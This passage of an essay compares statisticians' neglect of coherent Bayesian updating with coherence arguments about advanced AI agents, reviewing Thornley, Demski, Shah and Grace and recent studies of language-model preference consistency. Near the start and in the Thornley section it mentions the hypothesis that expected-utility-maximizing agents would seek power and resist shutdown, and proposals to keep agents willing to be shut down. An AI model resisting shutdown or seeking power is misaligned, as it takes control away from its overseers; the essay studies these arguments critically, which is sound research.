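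The increased use of posterior distributions is only weak support for Lindley because, as de Finetti warned, people can use Bayesian methods without accepting the norm behind them. Dawid wrote in the discussion of Lindley's paper that the power of the new computing was perhaps a far stronger argument for Bayesian methods than their logic. Cox added that people who use a few flat priors can regard the calculation as a technical device for producing sensible confidence intervals.

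Machine learning comes closest to meeting the first premise of the argument from neglect, because its engineers need good predictions and quickly find out how good theirs are. They readily drop coherent updating when another method scores better. This is evidence against coherent updating as a procedure, at least when the prior and likelihood are chosen only for convenience. It is weak evidence against coherent updating as an ideal, because the ideal assumes a prior that somebody actually believes.

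A fairer test of Lindley's prediction would require eliciting a prior to become as easy and reliable as computing a posterior is now. If scientists could then state a well-informed prior in an afternoon and still chose the default, the effort of thinking would no longer explain their neglect of the theory.

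## What the history implies for coherence arguments about AI agents

Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI expect capable agents to maximize expected utility, the norm that most statisticians neglected. They argue that an agent that does not follow this norm will sometimes give up things it values for nothing, and that capable agents will not do this. Many add that an agent that does follow it would probably seek power and resist attempts to shut it down.

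### The argument in premises

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in papers from 2007 on. He claimed that an agent's choices must maximize expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources without benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later argued that a large family of theorems supports the same conclusion. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, sets out the argument before attacking it:

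1. There are theorems which state that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless its choices fit the maximization of expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So the choices of such agents will fit the maximization of expected utility.

### Demski's version

In *Complete Class* (2018), Abram Demski looked for a better foundation than Dutch books and money pumps. Those arguments rely on losses an agent would suffer in hypothetical games, which may not resemble any decision it faces. He preferred Wald's complete class theorem, by which every admissible rule is a Bayes procedure for some prior, because it lets a critic show the agent a better option. The buyer with the perverse rule, for instance, could lower her risk in both states by tossing a coin to choose between two other rules, so she had reason to switch rules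 regardless of her beliefs about the batch.

An argument for using probabilities and utilities should not start by assuming them, as Wald's theorem does. Demski therefore counts measurement errors as part of the world, so "it is zero degrees and the thermometer reads one" is a separate world. He also replaces the numerical loss with a ranking of the options in each world, and sketches how to recover numbers from the rankings. His sketch drops two of utility theory's usual axioms but keeps completeness, which requires the agent to rank every pair of options or be indifferent between them.

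In a comment on the post, Jessica Taylor objected that the theorem lets an observer rationalize a choice as Bayesian but does not show how the agent made it. For instance, two people who bargain by a standard formula can reach an outcome such that no other would be better for both, even though neither of them maximized a weighted sum of their utilities. Demski basically agreed. Similarly, the buyer who rejects batches because her firm's manual requires it behaves in a way that fits a prior she has never held.

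### An agent that cannot rank everything

Thornley denies the first premise. Savage's theorem, like John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, derives expected utility from axioms that do not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. Wald's theorem concerns domination but assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

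An agent with incomplete preferences has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. It may, for example, have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. If it has a gap, it may still have no preference between those two, although it prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. No utility function fits this pattern, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar.

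Such an agent seems easy to exploit. It starts with the egg and a dollar. Someone offers to trade it the album for both, and it may accept because it has no preference. The same person then offers to trade the egg alone back for the album, and it may accept again. If it accepts both trades, it has the egg but has lost the dollar.

Thornley's answer is that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. It ends with either the album or the egg plus the dollar, and it prefers neither to the other.

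Thornley also argues that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy could force it to choose C against its preferences only if B is worse than A and C is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A, so the agent would have foreseen that both later options were worse than A and would have kept A.

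The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has defended a money pump for completeness by assuming that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still ahead. On this view, the agent may not refuse the egg merely because it once had a dollar as well. Thornley replies that a rule of rationality isn't enough for the argument about AI, which has to predict that advanced agents will ignore the options they have turned down, and that these agents would have good reason to take those options into account.

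### Replies to Thornley

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that an opponent could swap incomparable goods in whatever direction completes the money pump, since an agent without a preference would not object. An agent that follows Thornley's policy does object, so this reply fails as it stands. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that nobody can view as Bayesian but that is still not dominated. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, also found completeness reasonable and wanted a realistic case. Thornley offered only the abstract pattern of three options. Another commenter suggested a system that would need too many resources to rank everything, one that copies the incomplete preferences of humans, and one that takes a default action in situations unlike its training.

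Other critics argued that the policy makes the agent look more and more like a maximizer. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, it must act as if it preferred the album to the egg. One commenter replied that the agent may still have no preference between the album and the egg with two dollars, and that it might never make enough varied choices to close all the gaps in its preferences. Remembering what it turned down also takes up memory the agent could use for something else.

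Chance makes the policy harder to apply. Suppose the agent turns down a safe option for a promising gamble and loses. Under the original policy, it would then refuse a slightly worse version of the safe option, even if that were now the best option available. Thornley accepted this point and limited the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since it turned the option down.

The amended policy still does not cover every case. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On heads he offers the agent a choice between the egg with a dollar and the album alone, and on tails a choice between the album with a dollar and the egg alone. The agent might choose the album on heads and the egg on tails, since neither choice goes against its preferences and it has turned down nothing beforehand. But the opposite choices would have given it the same chance of getting each item, plus a dollar for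 certain.

The agent can avoid this mistake if it compares whole plans before the toss. It then has three good plans: always take the egg, always take the album, or always take the dollar and whatever comes with it. Unlike the bad plan, each of these is best for some utility function. One commenter conjectured that such an agent acts as if it had chosen a utility function at random and then followed it, and Thornley thought this roughly matched a known theorem.

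Thornley therefore seems right that the theorems cited do not establish the first premise. His main target was the claim that a powerful agent that does not maximize expected utility would probably be driven to start doing so, and money pumps against incomplete preferences give little support to that claim. His critics can still make the weaker claim that, in this example, an observer who sees the agent carry out one good plan cannot tell it from a maximizer. The observer could tell the difference only by comparing the agent's choices across problems, or by seeing that an extra dollar on one option does not affect its choice. This difference could matter in practice, because Thornley has since proposed using incomplete preferences to keep AI agents willing to let people shut them down.

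### Behaviour that maximizes something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection. He argued that even if we knew every advanced agent maximized expected utility, we could infer nothing about its behaviour, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A creature that twitches on the ground maximizes utility if we assign 1 to those twitches and 0 to everything else. Similarly, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home ends where she started, but she is not the victim of a money pump if she wanted the trip. The post *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

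Katja Grace tried to supply that connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She granted that coherence rules out no behaviour but argued that it can make some behaviour more probable. She distinguished an agent that merely looks coherent from one whose actual preferences are consistent. In her example, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it first had for $5. We could invent a utility function that this sequence maximizes, but if the program really wants a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change.

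Grace thinks this kind of pressure can come from an agent that corrects itself, from designers or training that select for success, and from competition with more coherent agents. She expects the resulting agent to resemble the original one. An agent that values a red ball at anything from 10 to 15 blue ones is more likely to settle on 12 than to start wanting to make one exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less, and so pursue its goals more effectively.

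She does not claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans still make the inconsistent choices Allais described after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace also wrote, lists conditions for the pressure to change an agent. The agent must detect the inconsistency, expect a loss large enough to be worth addressing, treat that loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to alter its preferences.

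### How far statistics is a guide

Statisticians met some of these conditions. Savage and Lindley told them where their methods were incoherent, and they were free to change those methods, but they seldom saw a loss large enough to make them do it. When the waste could be measured, as with the navy's shells, statisticians removed it with a test that needs no prior. So pressure to avoid waste can improve what people do without giving them the beliefs and utilities that would justify their actions.

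Machine learning is a second precedent, since its engineers kept whatever methods predicted well, whether or not they were coherent. Developers who select AI agents by their scores on tasks may likewise get agents that are very good at those tasks but don't rank other outcomes consistently.

Some limits of the comparison favour the coherence argument. Statisticians rarely elicit priors, partly because an expert's time is expensive. A set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs, which would take a person about 350 hours to compare at ten seconds each. A program can answer that many questions cheaply, although its answers need not express settled preferences.

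Small losses also matter more to an agent that acts very often. The buyer could sensibly keep an incoherent test that lost her 0.24 units per batch, but a purchasing program that handles a million batches would lose 240,000 units. If its training penalizes these losses, the program may learn to avoid them even if no one specifies a prior. Training does not discourage inconsistencies that never lower the training score, and it need not remove preferential gaps from an agent that already avoids dominated strategies.

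Many statisticians also wrote for readers with different priors and losses, which gave them a reason to resist coherence. An AI agent may lack that reason. If it trades or buys for one owner, it is closer to the single decision maker whom Savage's theory suits best. The history therefore gives little reason to doubt that AI agents will make consistent choices where someone measures the losses. It gives better reason to doubt that these agents will also have a single utility function and act on it everywhere.

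### How consistent language models are

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the preferences of 23 language models over 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it preferred, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question with the order reversed and combined the answers. They then fitted a model that gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that

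P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If two outcomes have average utilities one unit apart and variances of 1, the model should choose the better one 76% of the time.

Larger language models were more decisive and had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1%, compared with 25% for answers chosen by coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

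The result on cycles is strong evidence that the answers form a ranking. The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy for it, but a model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot indicate that it has no ranking of two outcomes. If it chose the egg and the album equally often, it might be indifferent or might have no ranking of the two. To find out, researchers would have to add a dollar to the egg and ask again. Combining the answers from both orders of the options also hides one kind of inconsistency, because a model that always answers "A" will appear indifferent between all outcomes.

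Later work has reproduced the consistent rankings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four domains: religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used for fitting, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 pairings of model and domain. Consistency did not clearly rise with model size here. The small Qwen3.5-9B averaged 93.6%, about the same as the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 at 93.4%. All seven averages lay between 93.4% and 95.6%, so the test may be too easy to separate recent models, and the earlier trend may have levelled off.

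Expected-utility theory requires more than a ranking of outcomes, because the distances between them must also be consistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this with amounts of money. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a chair, it should also estimate that she would pay $10 to exchange the chair for the lamp. The models' answers departed so far from this pattern that no single utility function could faithfully summarize them. These were judgements about what a person wants, so they do not directly contradict results about a model's own choices.

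Critics also doubt that a model has one set of preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that a model's preferences change with the context in which people deploy it. It cites earlier studies in which models' questionnaire answers changed with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the format of the answers. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over some such changes and treated the remaining inconsistency as random variation. That is reasonable if the inconsistency is noise, but a model that ranks outcomes one way as a tutor and another way as a trader would have two consistent rankings, so no single utility function would describe it.

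In 2024 Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested whether language models' probability forecasts allowed arbitrage, which is equivalent to de Finetti's Dutch book. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. This suggests that selecting models for accuracy may improve their coherence as a side effect, which rarely happened in the history of statistics. But consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster that gives each candidate in a two-way race a 50% chance is perfectly consistent even though it uses no information about the candidates.

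All these tests rely on models' stated preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead examines choices among tasks, and criticizes an earlier experiment that was presented as doing so but only described a hypothetical case. It cites one 2026 study that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences, and another that found nearly identical stated values across models but behaviour that often departed from them.

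A model's answers may also be consistent because it ranks outcomes by an internal measure that guides its actions, or because it has learned from text how a certain kind of person answers such questions. Mazeika and colleagues report finding representations of utility inside the models, but a model could contain these without acting on them. A more direct test is whether a model will work harder for an outcome it says it prefers. *AI Revealed Preferences* reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried this in 2026 and found no reliable effect.
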